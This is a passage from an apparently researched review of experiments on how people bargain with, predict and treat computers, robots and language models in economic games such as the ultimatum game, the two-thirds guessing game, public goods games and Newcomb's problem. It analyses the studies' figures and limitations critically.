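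Panico, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *The involvement of rTPJ in intention attribution during social decision making*, used this game to study the right TPJ, one of the regions that respond more to opponents who try to win. They disturbed the region with magnetic pulses to see whether decisions changed, whereas brain scans can show only that a region is active during a decision. As each offer appeared, the participant received half a second of pulses over the right TPJ or, for comparison, over the top of the head.

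The participants, all women, believed they were playing for coins against a student from another university, and they expected to exchange the coins for a gift of equivalent value. In reality, a computer made the offers, nobody received the proposer's coins, and every participant got a gift of the same value. The main analysis covered the 19 women who reported afterwards that they had felt, at least moderately, that they were playing another person.

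These 19 participants refused 8:2 most often when the proposer could have offered 5:5. They refused it less often when the proposer had no alternative, but still more often than they refused fair offers. Stimulating the right TPJ increased refusals only when the proposer had no alternative. Panico and colleagues had expected stimulation to increase refusals of every kind of offer if the region was involved in decisions in general, and of all 8:2 offers if it was involved in judging fairness. They interpret the narrower effect as a sign that stimulation made it harder for participants to recognise that the proposer could not have made a better offer.

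The evidence for the increase is fairly strong. Its Bayes factor is 11.6, meaning the data are 11.6 times as likely if stimulation had an effect as if it had none. The evidence that stimulation had no effect on the other 8:2 offers is weak, favouring no effect by only about two to one, so the pattern may be less selective than it looks. The increase is also somewhat unexpected given an earlier scanning study, in which the right TPJ was more active when people refused offers from proposers with no alternative. That result alone might have suggested that disturbing the region would reduce such refusals.

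In an exploratory analysis, Panico and colleagues compared the 19 believers with another seven women who had doubted the cover story. The doubters refused more offers from the proposer with no alternative than the believers did, whichever site the researchers stimulated. The researchers suggest that people make allowances for a proposer's lack of choice only if they think there is a real proposer.

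This explanation fits the responses to the other offers poorly. If the doubters thought there was no proposer, they had nobody to blame for an 8:2 split when 5:5 was available, so they should have refused fewer of those offers than the other women did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly. Panico and colleagues also suggest that the doubters were trying to maximise their return, yet each refusal cost them two coins. There were only seven doubters, so the difference that needs explaining could easily be due to chance. The women also rated their belief after playing, so those who had disliked the game may have been readier to say that it felt unreal. Panico and colleagues treat the comparison only as a source of hypotheses.

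### Who benefits from the computer's earnings

If people accept a computer's unfair offers because nobody gets its share, they should behave differently when somebody does. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) had people play against humans and algorithms, and varied whether a person would benefit from the algorithm's earnings. Participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they were more willing to give up money when a person would benefit. A proposer gives up money by offering more, and a responder by refusing an offer, so it helps to look at the two roles separately.

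Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, ran a bargaining experiment with 78 participants at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Some played against each other and others against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. They played an alternating-offer game, which extends the ultimatum game by allowing counteroffers. Player 1 proposes a split of 100 points. If player 2 refuses, she makes a counteroffer, and if player 1 refuses that, he makes a final offer. Each further stage reduces what the points are worth, multiplying player 1's by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

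GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in all but 7 of 260 games. A participant couldn't gain by refusing 40, because even if she demanded all 100 points in the second stage and got them, they would be worth only 40 to her by then. Refusing therefore made little sense except as a protest.

The table shows how participants responded to unfair opening offers, which Fu and colleagues define as anything below 50.

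| Player 1 | Who gets player 1's points | Unfair offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | That participant | 87 of 102 (85.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Nobody | 111 of 129 (86.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Possibly another participant | 123 of 126 (97.6%) |

In the third condition, each participant had an equal chance of being paid for her own result or for the result of an AI that had played the same role against somebody else. The researchers explained this rule but, to avoid steering participants, didn't point out that it meant points left to the AI might go to another person.

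When nobody received the AI's points, participants refused its unfair offers 18 times, about as often as they refused a person's. Envy can't explain these refusals, because no other person came out ahead. When another participant might benefit from the AI's points, refusals fell to 3. If envy were the reason for refusing, they should have risen, because the AI's 60 points could now put another person ahead.

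Fu and colleagues' result counts against the idea that participants in Sanfey and colleagues' 2003 study accepted more offers from the computer only because nobody received its share. If someone had received that share, participants might have rejected even fewer of the computer's offers, widening the gap between human and computer partners. But a 60:40 split is only mildly unequal, and the 2003 participants accepted the vast majority of 7:3 offers. Envy and blame may both matter more at 8:2 or 9:1. Fu and colleagues' statistical test also treats repeated decisions by the same 26 people in each condition as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the fall from 18 to 3.

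The beneficiary in Osaka hadn't chosen the offer, so a refusal would have taken money from an innocent person. Blount's responders may have had the same concern, since refusing the random device's split would also have cost the other participant money. Responders can spare someone who had no say in an offer without holding any view about the machine's intentions, but they must still judge who is responsible for the offer.

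Participants proposing a split showed no such concern for the beneficiary. On average, they offered 41.7 points to a person, 38.2 to the AI when nobody received its points and 38.3 to the AI when another participant might receive them. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) likewise found that players in three-person bargaining made better first offers to opponents labelled human than to those labelled AI. In Fu and colleagues' study, roles changed at random each round, so the proposers were the same people who spared the beneficiary when responding. Fu and colleagues think that player 1's strong bargaining position made proposers less generous, and that responders see the harm to the other person more directly when deciding whether to refuse an offer.

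Later experiments haven't consistently reproduced the gap between people and computers found in 2003. Ozkes and colleagues found little difference. Fu and colleagues found none for unfair opening offers, but they cite an experiment by Borthakur and others (2025) in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable ones from a person. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) found in *For What It's Worth* that people give up money to avoid bargaining with AI systems, and someone with that aversion might refuse an AI's offer more often without blaming the AI more or thinking that it meant anything by the offer.

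### Refusing in order to teach

A responder may also refuse in order to teach the proposer, since one who loses $8 by being greedy may offer more next time. Refusing can't change the offers of a computer that makes preset ones. A responder who refuses only to teach would therefore accept an 8:2 split from the computer and refuse it from a person, even if she didn't care about intent.

In Sanfey and colleagues' experiment, participants in the ultimatum game wouldn't have gained by rejecting an unfair offer to teach a human proposer to be fairer, either. They played each person once, and the researchers told them that the other partners wouldn't hear about their decisions. They did play a round of the prisoner's dilemma with each partner afterwards, which might have given them a reason to look tough. But Sanfey and colleagues had found almost the same refusal rates in an ultimatum game with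 no further task. Participants may still have been following a habit from everyday life, where they often stand up to people they will meet again.

The mini-ultimatum game doesn't rule out teaching as a motive for rejecting offers. A responder who wanted to teach proposers to be fair would refuse 8:2 when 5:5 was available and accept it when there was no alternative, because a lesson is useful only to a proposer who could have made a fairer offer. A responder who blamed the proposer would make the same choices.

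Treiman, Ho and Kool found in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that participants in ultimatum games also gave up money to train an AI to be fair. Because many AI systems now learn from their users, a responder may refuse an AI's unfair offer so that its later offers improve, even if she doesn't believe it intended to cheat her. This makes it harder to infer from a refusal that she blames the AI.

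### Suspiciously generous offers

Responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half the money, according to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*. It gives two reasons, neither of which involves suspicion of the proposer. Responders disliked very unequal outcomes even in their own favour, or they didn't want a debt that would be hard to repay.

Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) studied refusals that do involve suspicion in *Too good to be true*. Vonasch and others had earlier found that people were less likely to accept a stranger's cookie if the stranger also offered to pay them to eat it. They attributed this to "phantom costs", hidden drawbacks that people imagine when someone is more generous than self-interest would allow and doesn't give a good enough reason. For example, people might imagine that the cookie is poisoned. Lebrun and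 colleagues asked whether people would be just as suspicious of a robot.

A young man or a small humanoid robot called Nao told people that there were cookies left over from a meal with friends, and offered them one. In half the cases, the offer included $2 for eating the cookie. Online, 466 Americans saw a photograph and said what they would do. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 224 people, nearly all students, met the man or the robot in person. They did not know that they were in an experiment or that a researcher was operating the robot remotely. The coefficients of the published regression give the following acceptance rates.

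| | Cookie | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, online | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

Offering money reduced acceptance in all four cases. Twelve of the people counted as accepting the money offer in person took the cookie but left the coin, so the table overstates how many people took the money. In person, the drop was larger for the man than for the robot, but the regression gave no good evidence that the effect of the money differed between them.

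The online participants also rated the offers on a seven-point scale. Adding the money made them suspicious of both the man and the robot, but more suspicious of the man. Their average agreement that the man had hidden reasons rose from 3.3 to 5.1. For the robot, it rose from 2.8 to only 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, where people neither agree nor disagree. Ratings of good intentions fell from 5.1 to 3.3 for the man and from 5.2 to 4.4 for the robot.

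Comparisons between the man and the robot on campus are less reliable, because 388 people noticed the robot and walked on, compared with 17 for the man. Those who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious or trusting.

Lebrun and colleagues conclude that people can treat robots as social agents with hidden intentions, but some participants may have attributed intent to the robot's owner instead. Somebody must have given the robot its cookies and coin, so a passer-by may suspect the owner of a prank or guess that the robot is part of a study (nine people did guess, and the researchers excluded them). Anyone who suspects the owner is treating the robot as that person's tool. The rating question mentioned only the robot's reasons, but a participant who had its owner in mind could have agreed with it too.

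## Predicting what an AI partner will do

A responder in the ultimatum game sees the offer before she decides. When both players choose at once, a player has to predict her partner's move, and she can do so without thinking that the partner intends anything. If the partner is a computer, she might treat it as a rule-follower and expect heads after tails because it has alternated between them so far. She might treat it as a perfect reasoner, as Dennett's chess player does, and expect whichever move gives it the best chance of winning. Or she might think it has aims of its own, such as sharing the prize, and expect a move that serves them. Only in the last case is she attributing intent to the computer. But all three approaches can lead to the same prediction, so her choice often doesn't show which one she used.

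### Machines as rule-followers

To test whether people expect a machine to follow a rule or pursue a goal, an experimenter can create a situation in which the two lead to different actions. Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, describe an experiment of this kind by Levin and others. A person, a robot or a computer reached for one of two objects on a grid, and the objects then swapped places. An agent that wanted the object should now reach for its new location, while one that followed a rule about where to reach should return to the old location. Adults expected the person to follow the object and the machines to return to the old location.

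However, people don't distinguish sharply between humans and computers. In *The interrelationship between concepts about agency and students’ use of teachable-agent learning*, students made goal-based predictions 63% of the time for a person, 43% for a computer, and 41% for Betty, a software character that students teach. Having worked with Betty made no reliable difference.

Terada and Yamada tested whether such expectations affect play in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They used matching pennies, in which both players pick heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each of 85 Japanese students played online against one opponent, whom they saw on video: a man, a small humanoid robot, a bear-like robot or a laptop. They played 15 games of six rounds each, and the last round of each game was worth 20 times as much as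 the others.

A program chose the moves in the same way for every opponent. In each of the first three games, it followed a simple pattern, such as all heads or strict alternation, to the end. From the fourth game on, it kept to a pattern for five rounds and broke it in the valuable sixth round. Nearly everyone lost the sixth round of the fourth game. After that, the best reply was to bet that the pattern would break, because the program never changed its method again. From then on, students who faced a machine won the sixth round more often than students who faced the man.

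Terada and Yamada think the students took the machine to have switched to a new rule that they could exploit. They think the students saw that the man might trick them again, so they tried to be unpredictable against him. In a separate survey, 25 students had rated the man less predictable than any of the machines, more likely to have a mind, and less bound by fixed rules.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the students' strategies only from how often they won. A student who kept expecting the old pattern to hold would also have lost, even without trying to be unpredictable. People can also expect varied behaviour without attributing intent, as they do with a roulette wheel. The experiment does show that thinking of an opponent as a person can make predictions worse, since the man's moves followed a rule and the students who faced him were slower to exploit it.

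### Level-k reasoning

A language model is less obviously a rule-follower than a laptop running a game, and people may expect it to reason better than they do. The guessing game, won by the player whose guess is closest to two thirds of the average guess, can show whether they do expect this.

Economists sort players into levels by how many steps they reason. A level-0 player picks a number from 0 to 100 at random, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Each further level brings the number closer to zero, the Nash equilibrium. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) reports that people most often choose numbers that match levels 1 and 2.

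The usual figures leave out the player's own effect on the average, which is negligible in a large group but not in a group of three. If both opponents choose *y*, a player hits the target exactly by choosing *x* so that *x* = ⅔ × (2*y* + *x*)/3, which gives *x* = 4*y*/7. For three players the sequence is therefore about 50, 29, 16 and 9.

A player's level reflects what she expects of others as well as how well she can reason. Someone who could reason all the way to zero may still choose 22 because she thinks the others will stop at 33. If the same person picks a lower number when her opponents change from students to language models, she probably expects the models to pick lower numbers too. In this respect, level-k reasoning resembles a simple version of the recursive opponent models that researchers build into game-playing programs.

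### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the three-player game for £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Half the students chose a lower number against the models, by an average of 18 points, and most of the rest chose a higher number, by an average of 7 points. Three students chose zero against other students, and 11 chose zero against the models.

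Much of the change came from students who reasoned well. Barak and Costa-Gomes identified 12 strong reasoners, who had to choose zero in at least one two-player game, where zero can never lose; find the winning number when they knew what everyone else had picked; and, in one of the two-player games, make a choice that made sense given their own predictions of what other students would do. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 11 zero choices came from this group (one passage implies four and another six), but either way the group's share of those choices was far larger than its share of the sample.

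In explaining why they chose zero against the models, six students mentioned the models' ability to reason, for instance because ChatGPT and Claude would have encountered similar problems before. Four expected cooperation, since three players who all choose zero split the prize equally. The students who expected good reasoning needed to assume only that the models were trying to win, while those who expected cooperation credited them with the further aim of sharing the prize, which is closer to attributing intent. Barak and Costa-Gomes couldn't have distinguished the two groups without the written explanations, because both chose the same number.

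Some of the difference between 29 and 23 may come from practice. The students always played the models after they had played each other, and people tend to choose lower numbers as they think the game through. In three of the four sessions, students had played several versions of the game before the one used in the comparison. In those three sessions, the gap was only 4 points and not statistically significant, although the share of zero choices still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%. The instructions also called the opponents "advanced language models", which may have encouraged students to expect sophisticated play.

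Barak and Costa-Gomes had put the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, and both models had in fact chosen 50, the number a level-0 player would choose on average. Claude's answer included some reasoning about the highest possible targets before settling on the middle as a compromise. ChatGPT's answer wrongly brought in the centipede game, a different game.

The students' mistaken beliefs about the models did not put them at a disadvantage. If both opponents choose 50 and the student chooses *x*, the target is 2(100 + *x*)/9, which gives the results below.

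| Student's choice | Target | Student's distance from target | Each model's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 23 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 22.7 |
| 29 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 21.3 |
| 49 | 33.1 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Every choice below 50 wins the whole £3. A student who chose zero because she expected the models to reason flawlessly earned as much as one who guessed that the models would choose 50 and so chose 29. Winning therefore doesn't prove that a player understood the opponent correctly, and the same is true of a program that wins against people.

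The students' expectations fit later models better. In October 2025, Kim put a version of the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 50 times for each type of opponent. GPT-3.5 Turbo still typically chose 50 whoever its opponents were. But 21 of the models chose lower numbers when told their opponents were other AI models than when told they were humans. These 21 typically chose about 20 against humans. Against other AI models, 12 of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically chose zero, while the other nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, lowered their choices but did not usually choose zero. Against two opponents who choose 20, a student who chose 23 would lose, because the target would be 14, but a student who chose zero would still win. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) similarly notes that more capable models reason towards the equilibrium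 and away from how people play.

People don't always change their play for an AI opponent, even when they have reason to. In Colonel Blotto, players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and a good division depends on how opponents divide theirs. *Not Yet* (2026) compared two tournaments, the second of which added language models' strategies to the pool of opponents. It found little evidence that people changed their strategies in response. The paper suggests that they may have reasoned from the rules of the game rather than from who was playing. Blotto is much harder than the guessing game, so players may also have suspected that the models would play differently but not known how to respond.

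People do not generally expect AI to be more cooperative, either. Participants in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* expected slightly less kindness from an AI than from a person (0.61 versus 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also played a coordination game, in which players do well by choosing the same option. Participants chose the most popular option 64% of the time when playing with a person and 57% of the time with the AI. They may have been less confident that the AI would find the same option obvious.

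### The prediction gap

The guessing game measures expectations only indirectly, so Globig and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Machine*, asked people to forecast what other players would do in a repeated public goods game. The 794 participants made larger errors about AI players than about human ones, and the errors tended to go in the same direction. Globig and colleagues call this the prediction gap. Participants also responded less to cooperative norms when they played with AI.

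In a second experiment, with 314 participants, Globig and colleagues described the AI as either intentional or mechanistic. The intentional description substantially reduced the errors and also narrowed the difference in cooperation between AI and human partners. It changed people's initial expectations, but not how they revised them after seeing what the AI did.

A simple model of learning shows why it matters whether a description changes a player's first forecast or how fast she learns. Suppose a partner always contributes 12 tokens, and after each round the player moves her forecast 30% of the way towards the contribution she just saw. If she starts by expecting 4 tokens, her error is 8 at first and about 1.3 after five rounds. If a different description leads her to start at 10, her error is 2 at first and about 0.3 after five rounds. The second description gives her a better starting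 point, but she learns at the same rate, and the difference between the two forecasts shrinks from 6 tokens to about 1.

Describing the AI as "intentional" changed people's first forecast but not how they learned. The word may have led them to expect a partner that plays roughly like a person, and they could expect this without believing that the AI had intentions. A plain statement of how much the AI usually contributes might have worked just as well. A change in learning would have suggested that people were interpreting each contribution differently, perhaps as a sign of what the AI was trying to do. Because the description changed only the first forecast, the prediction gap should matter most in short encounters and fade as people gain experience of the same partner.

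Describing an AI as intentional would help in this way only if the AI plays roughly as people do. In the public goods game reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, human contributions declined over the rounds, as they usually do, but contributions from language models of every size stayed flat or rose. Someone who expected such a model to behave like a person would make worse predictions each round until she noticed the difference, and calling the model intentional could widen the prediction gap.

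Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found that people's estimates of what their partners had contributed were about equally accurate whether or not they were told that one partner was an AI. The 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one program, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. Each player received 100 tokens a round. On average, participants' estimates were 0.3 tokens too high when the program was labelled an AI and 0.8 too low when it was labelled a human. Average contributions under the two labels differed by less than half a token, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5.

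The two results conflict less than they appear to. Mutzner and colleagues asked for these estimates after the last round, when participants had seen ten totals and could have corrected early errors. Participants also saw only the group's total contribution, not the AI's. The program gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, but this had no significant effect on what people contributed. If participants couldn't detect such a large difference in the program's behaviour, its label was unlikely to matter. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the label might have an effect if people could see each player's contribution.

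### Predicting pilots

An AI can be hard to predict because of what people believe about it or because of how it behaves. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, separated these two causes with a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After 30 practice attempts, 119 students in Zurich watched recordings that stopped between half and three quarters of the way through a landing, and bet on whether it would succeed. The recordings showed 20 attempts by a person and 20 by a small neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. The researchers chose them so that the person and the AI succeeded equally often. Half the students knew which pilot they were watching.

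| | AI, success | Human, success | AI, failure | Human, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the pilot | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Students who didn't know | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The table gives the share of landings that students predicted correctly. They did worse with the AI by about 9 percentage points overall, whether or not they knew it was an AI. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate than the students' predictions with the AI.

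The gap was just as large without the label, so the difference in flying must have caused it. People usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then brought it down. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground into place, which must have looked like a failing landing to anyone judging by what they would do themselves. Premack and Woodruff worried about the same mistake with Sarah, who might have chosen what she would do in the actor's place.

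The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for both pilots. Students who were better at landing the ship themselves were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate for either pilot. A player's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well she understands an AI opponent, at least when she gets no feedback, as in this part of the experiment.

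### Learning from a record of successes

People also have to decide how much a partner's record reveals about what it will do next. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed three groups, 900 people in total, the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. One group believed the sequences came from an AI model predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, and another believed they came from a person making the same kind of prediction. The third group believed they came from rolls of a die, where a roll was a success if it exceeded a fixed threshold that participants didn't know.

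Herold and colleagues analysed the answers of 810 people, after dropping the fastest and slowest. People were more likely to count on success when most of the eight outcomes had been successes than when most had been failures. The difference was 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the die. The human and the AI both differed clearly from the die. The gap between the human and the AI was significant in a regression that used every decision, but not in a simple comparison of the groups.

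The order of the outcomes mattered for the die but hardly at all for the AI or the human. People showed the gambler's fallacy with the die: they were about 14 points less likely to count on another success if the successes had come late in the sequence, as though a failure were now due. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", with some intentionality but less than a person.

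Belief in skill would explain the results even if participants attributed no intentions to the forecaster. Someone who thinks a forecaster is skilled will expect more successes after a good record, just as she will trust a thermometer that has been right all week. The figure for the die was low partly because participants made a mistake. The threshold was fixed within each sequence, so the die's record was informative too. If all six thresholds were equally likely at the start, the chance of another success is about 70% after six successes in eight and about 30% after two. A careful participant would have predicted success in the first case and not in the second, as with a skilled forecaster. People seem to have assumed that a die's record can't help predict its next result, so the results may reflect how they think of dice as much as how they think of AI.

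### When the AI predicts the player

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied the reverse case, in which people thought that the machine was predicting them. Their four experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

In the version for money, a participant could take both boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that she would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The AI had already made its prediction, so her choice couldn't change what was in the boxes, and taking both earned her $1 more whatever box B held. But if the AI predicted well, participants who took only box B would usually earn $3, while those who took both would usually earn $1.

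In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only box B when they believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided what went into the box. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% for the AI and 15% for a random device. Chatting with the language model GPT-4.1 beforehand made no difference. Across both experiments, the odds of taking only box B were 3.4 times as high with the AI as with a random device. The researchers had fixed the AI's supposed prediction in advance, so no AI actually made one.

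Naito and Shirado's explanation is that the AI led people to treat their own choice as evidence of what it had predicted. This is called evidential reasoning, and it favours taking only box B if the AI is accurate enough. If the AI is right with probability *q*, people who take only box B receive 3*q* dollars on average. People who take both boxes receive $1 when the AI is right and $4 when it is wrong, or 4 − 3*q* dollars on average. Taking only box B is therefore better when *q* is above two thirds.

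Participants in the second experiment thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking only box B earns $1.86 on average and taking both earns $2.14, so even someone who reasoned this way should have taken both. Some participants may have trusted the AI more than average, but those who took only box B didn't rate its accuracy significantly higher than those who took both did. Many may have vaguely felt that the AI would know if they took both, without weighing the odds. Others may not have thought about the prediction at all, since 15% to 26% gave up the extra dollar even when a random device had filled the box.

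The effect also occurs with human predictors. In a third experiment, participants read stories with a similar structure, such as one about whether to turn down a job interview because another company might have predicted their loyalty. They gave up the sure benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction. People evidently thought the AI could foresee their choices to some extent, but they deferred somewhat more to a human expert.

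In the last experiment, participants made the choice five times and saw after each round whether the AI had predicted correctly. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take both boxes, so those who took only box B earned nothing that round. The share taking only box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the fifth. That is about twice the 15% who did so with a random device, although the 15% comes from the second experiment, in which people chose only once. The AI's fixed prediction was correct more often as more participants switched to taking both boxes, and someone who saw only its rising accuracy might have concluded that it was learning to predict their choices.

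## Attributed agency, and how considerately people treat a partner

Someone who thinks an AI can foresee her choices may still see nothing wrong with cheating it. She can believe that a partner acts on purpose, plan around what it will do, or care what happens to it, and she can do any one of these without the others. A shopkeeper knows that a shoplifter acts on purpose and plans around him, but doesn't mind if he leaves with nothing. Parents care about a newborn without thinking that it cries on purpose. Dennett's chess player can plan against a computer without believing that it wants to win.

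Experimenters often find that people treat computers and AI less considerately than they treat other people. This difference is evidence that people attribute less intent to machines only if their concern for a partner depends on how much agency they attribute to it. Under the same condition, a large body of data on generosity and cooperation could also be evidence about the minds that people attribute to machines.

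### Asking people whether a partner has a mind

Researchers usually measure agency attribution by asking people, after an interaction, how far they agree with statements about their partner. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, used one scale for experience (the ability to feel) and another for agency (the ability to act and take responsibility for one's actions). A partner can score high on one and low on the other. Concern for a partner might well depend more on experience, since there is little reason to be kind to something that can't be pleased or hurt.

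Questionnaires that share the word "agency" don't always measure the same thing. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (2026; preprint 2025), Zhou, Corbett and colleagues treat responsibility as a separate judgement that builds on the attribution of agency, whereas Wang and colleagues' agency scale includes responsibility. Zhou and colleagues also note that researchers in this field tend to write their own questionnaires instead of reusing validated ones. Ordinary words are also ambiguous, so a participant who agrees that a computer "decided" to defect may mean only that the move came from its program.

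What people say about a machine can also differ from how they act towards it. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social habits to computers without thinking, even though they don't believe computers have feelings or intentions. For example, someone might thank a chatbot but, if asked, say that it has no feelings. Zhou and colleagues contrast this view with the Threshold Model of Social Influence. According to that model, people's automatic reactions to humans and machines are the same, but their deliberate responses are stronger when they believe they are dealing with a human.

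On either view, polite treatment is weak evidence that people attribute a mind to a partner. If people can be polite to something they consider mindless, they might also be inconsiderate to something they credit with intentions.

### Pooling 146 studies

Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies that appeared between 2003 and 2024, in which the human and artificial partners performed equally well. In one, participants gave an impromptu speech and received feedback from a robot or a human. Both followed the same script, the human practised speaking at the robot's pace, and the researchers matched their heights. No study of generative AI met the criteria for inclusion, so the results describe how people responded to earlier chatbots, robots and virtual characters.

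To combine studies that used different scales, Zhou and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*. This is the average response to the machine minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. A negative *g* means the machine got less of whatever the study measured than the human did. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

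| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Variation due to real differences (*I*²) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attribution | −0.705 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 94.6% | 11 |
| Responsibility attribution | −0.511 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 81.6% | 12 |
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 21.8% | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 0% | 8 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 32.3% | 13 |
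| Behavioural trust | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 60.8% | 18 |

On a seven-point agency scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a *g* of −0.705 would mean that people rate the machine about 1.1 points lower than the human. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 76% of the people who rate the machine give it less than the human's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the partners. The corresponding figure for strategic economic behaviour is about 53%.

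People showed less prosocial behaviour (voluntary acts that help a partner, such as sharing money in a dictator game) and less moral engagement (moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt) with machines than with humans. Behavioural trust, which means taking a risk on a partner or relying on it, hardly differed, and the data were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. For strategic economic behaviour, the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give machines as much "instrumental value" as humans but less "intrinsic value", meaning that people will work with a machine as readily as with a person but care less about it for its own sake.

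Strategic choices often have no natural "more" or "less", so the average result for strategy could hide differences in opposite directions that cancel out. The results varied only modestly from study to study, which makes large hidden differences less likely. Zhou and colleagues' definition of strategic behaviour also includes choices that people make partly out of fairness or reciprocity, so it doesn't separate strategy cleanly from concern.

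The studies behind the average for agency attribution varied widely in their results, and almost 95% of that variation came from real differences between studies rather than from chance (*I*²). How people met their partner explains part of it. Zhou and colleagues report a *g* of −1.254 in four face-to-face studies and −0.367 in seven studies that used a computer. The interval for the computer studies runs from −0.79 to 0.05, which includes both a large difference and none at all, so their claim that the difference between human and machine disappeared in those studies is too strong. Most of the games in this field take place on a screen, so −0.367 is the better guide to them.

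How much responsibility people assigned also depended on the setting. In nine online studies, people imagined an interaction and assigned the machine clearly less responsibility than the human (*g* = −0.630). In three laboratory studies with a real interaction, the difference was smaller and not significant (−0.188). People's general statements about machines may therefore be a poor guide to what they would say about one they have just dealt with.

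The two largest differences in the table are that people attribute less agency to machines and share less with them. Zhou and colleagues analysed each response separately, so their averages can't show whether the people who attributed the least agency also shared the least. The variation between studies is some evidence against the first difference causing the second. Agency attribution varied greatly from study to study, while the drop in prosocial behaviour was fairly steady, and the two should have varied together if one caused the other. This evidence is weak because the two sets of studies used different tasks and nine studies are too few to measure variation precisely.

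Another, simpler reason to give a computer less in a dictator game is that it has no use for the money. Someone who reasons this way is thinking about what the computer can enjoy or need, and may have no view about whether it acts on purpose.

### Human players with an AI label

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which people treated players labelled AI worse, although all the players were human. The 2,234 participants, from the United States, played online in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. Each round, a group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could settle the division by choosing the same one and staying with it for ten seconds, and the third could join them or be left with nothing. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of the round and lost value steadily until it reached zero after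 two minutes. Players couldn't talk, so they made offers by moving around a grid of possible divisions. The researchers paid each player for one round chosen at random.

Each player saw her opponents labeled "Human" or "AI" and herself labeled "You", so she didn't know which label the others saw on her. Since people made all the moves and nobody could adjust her play to fit her label, differences in earnings between the labels had to begin with how the others responded to them. The table shows the results from groups that contained both labels. The last two rows cover only players who faced one opponent labeled "Human" and one labeled "AI".

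| | Player labelled human | Player labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | 99.6p | 87.3p |
| Opening offer received from a player labelled human | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| Opening offer received from a player labelled AI | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. The researchers estimated that 29% of the gap came from being left out of deals and 71% from getting less in the deals they joined. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of bargaining, Baranski, Geraldes and others had found that women earned less than men mainly because the other players left them out.

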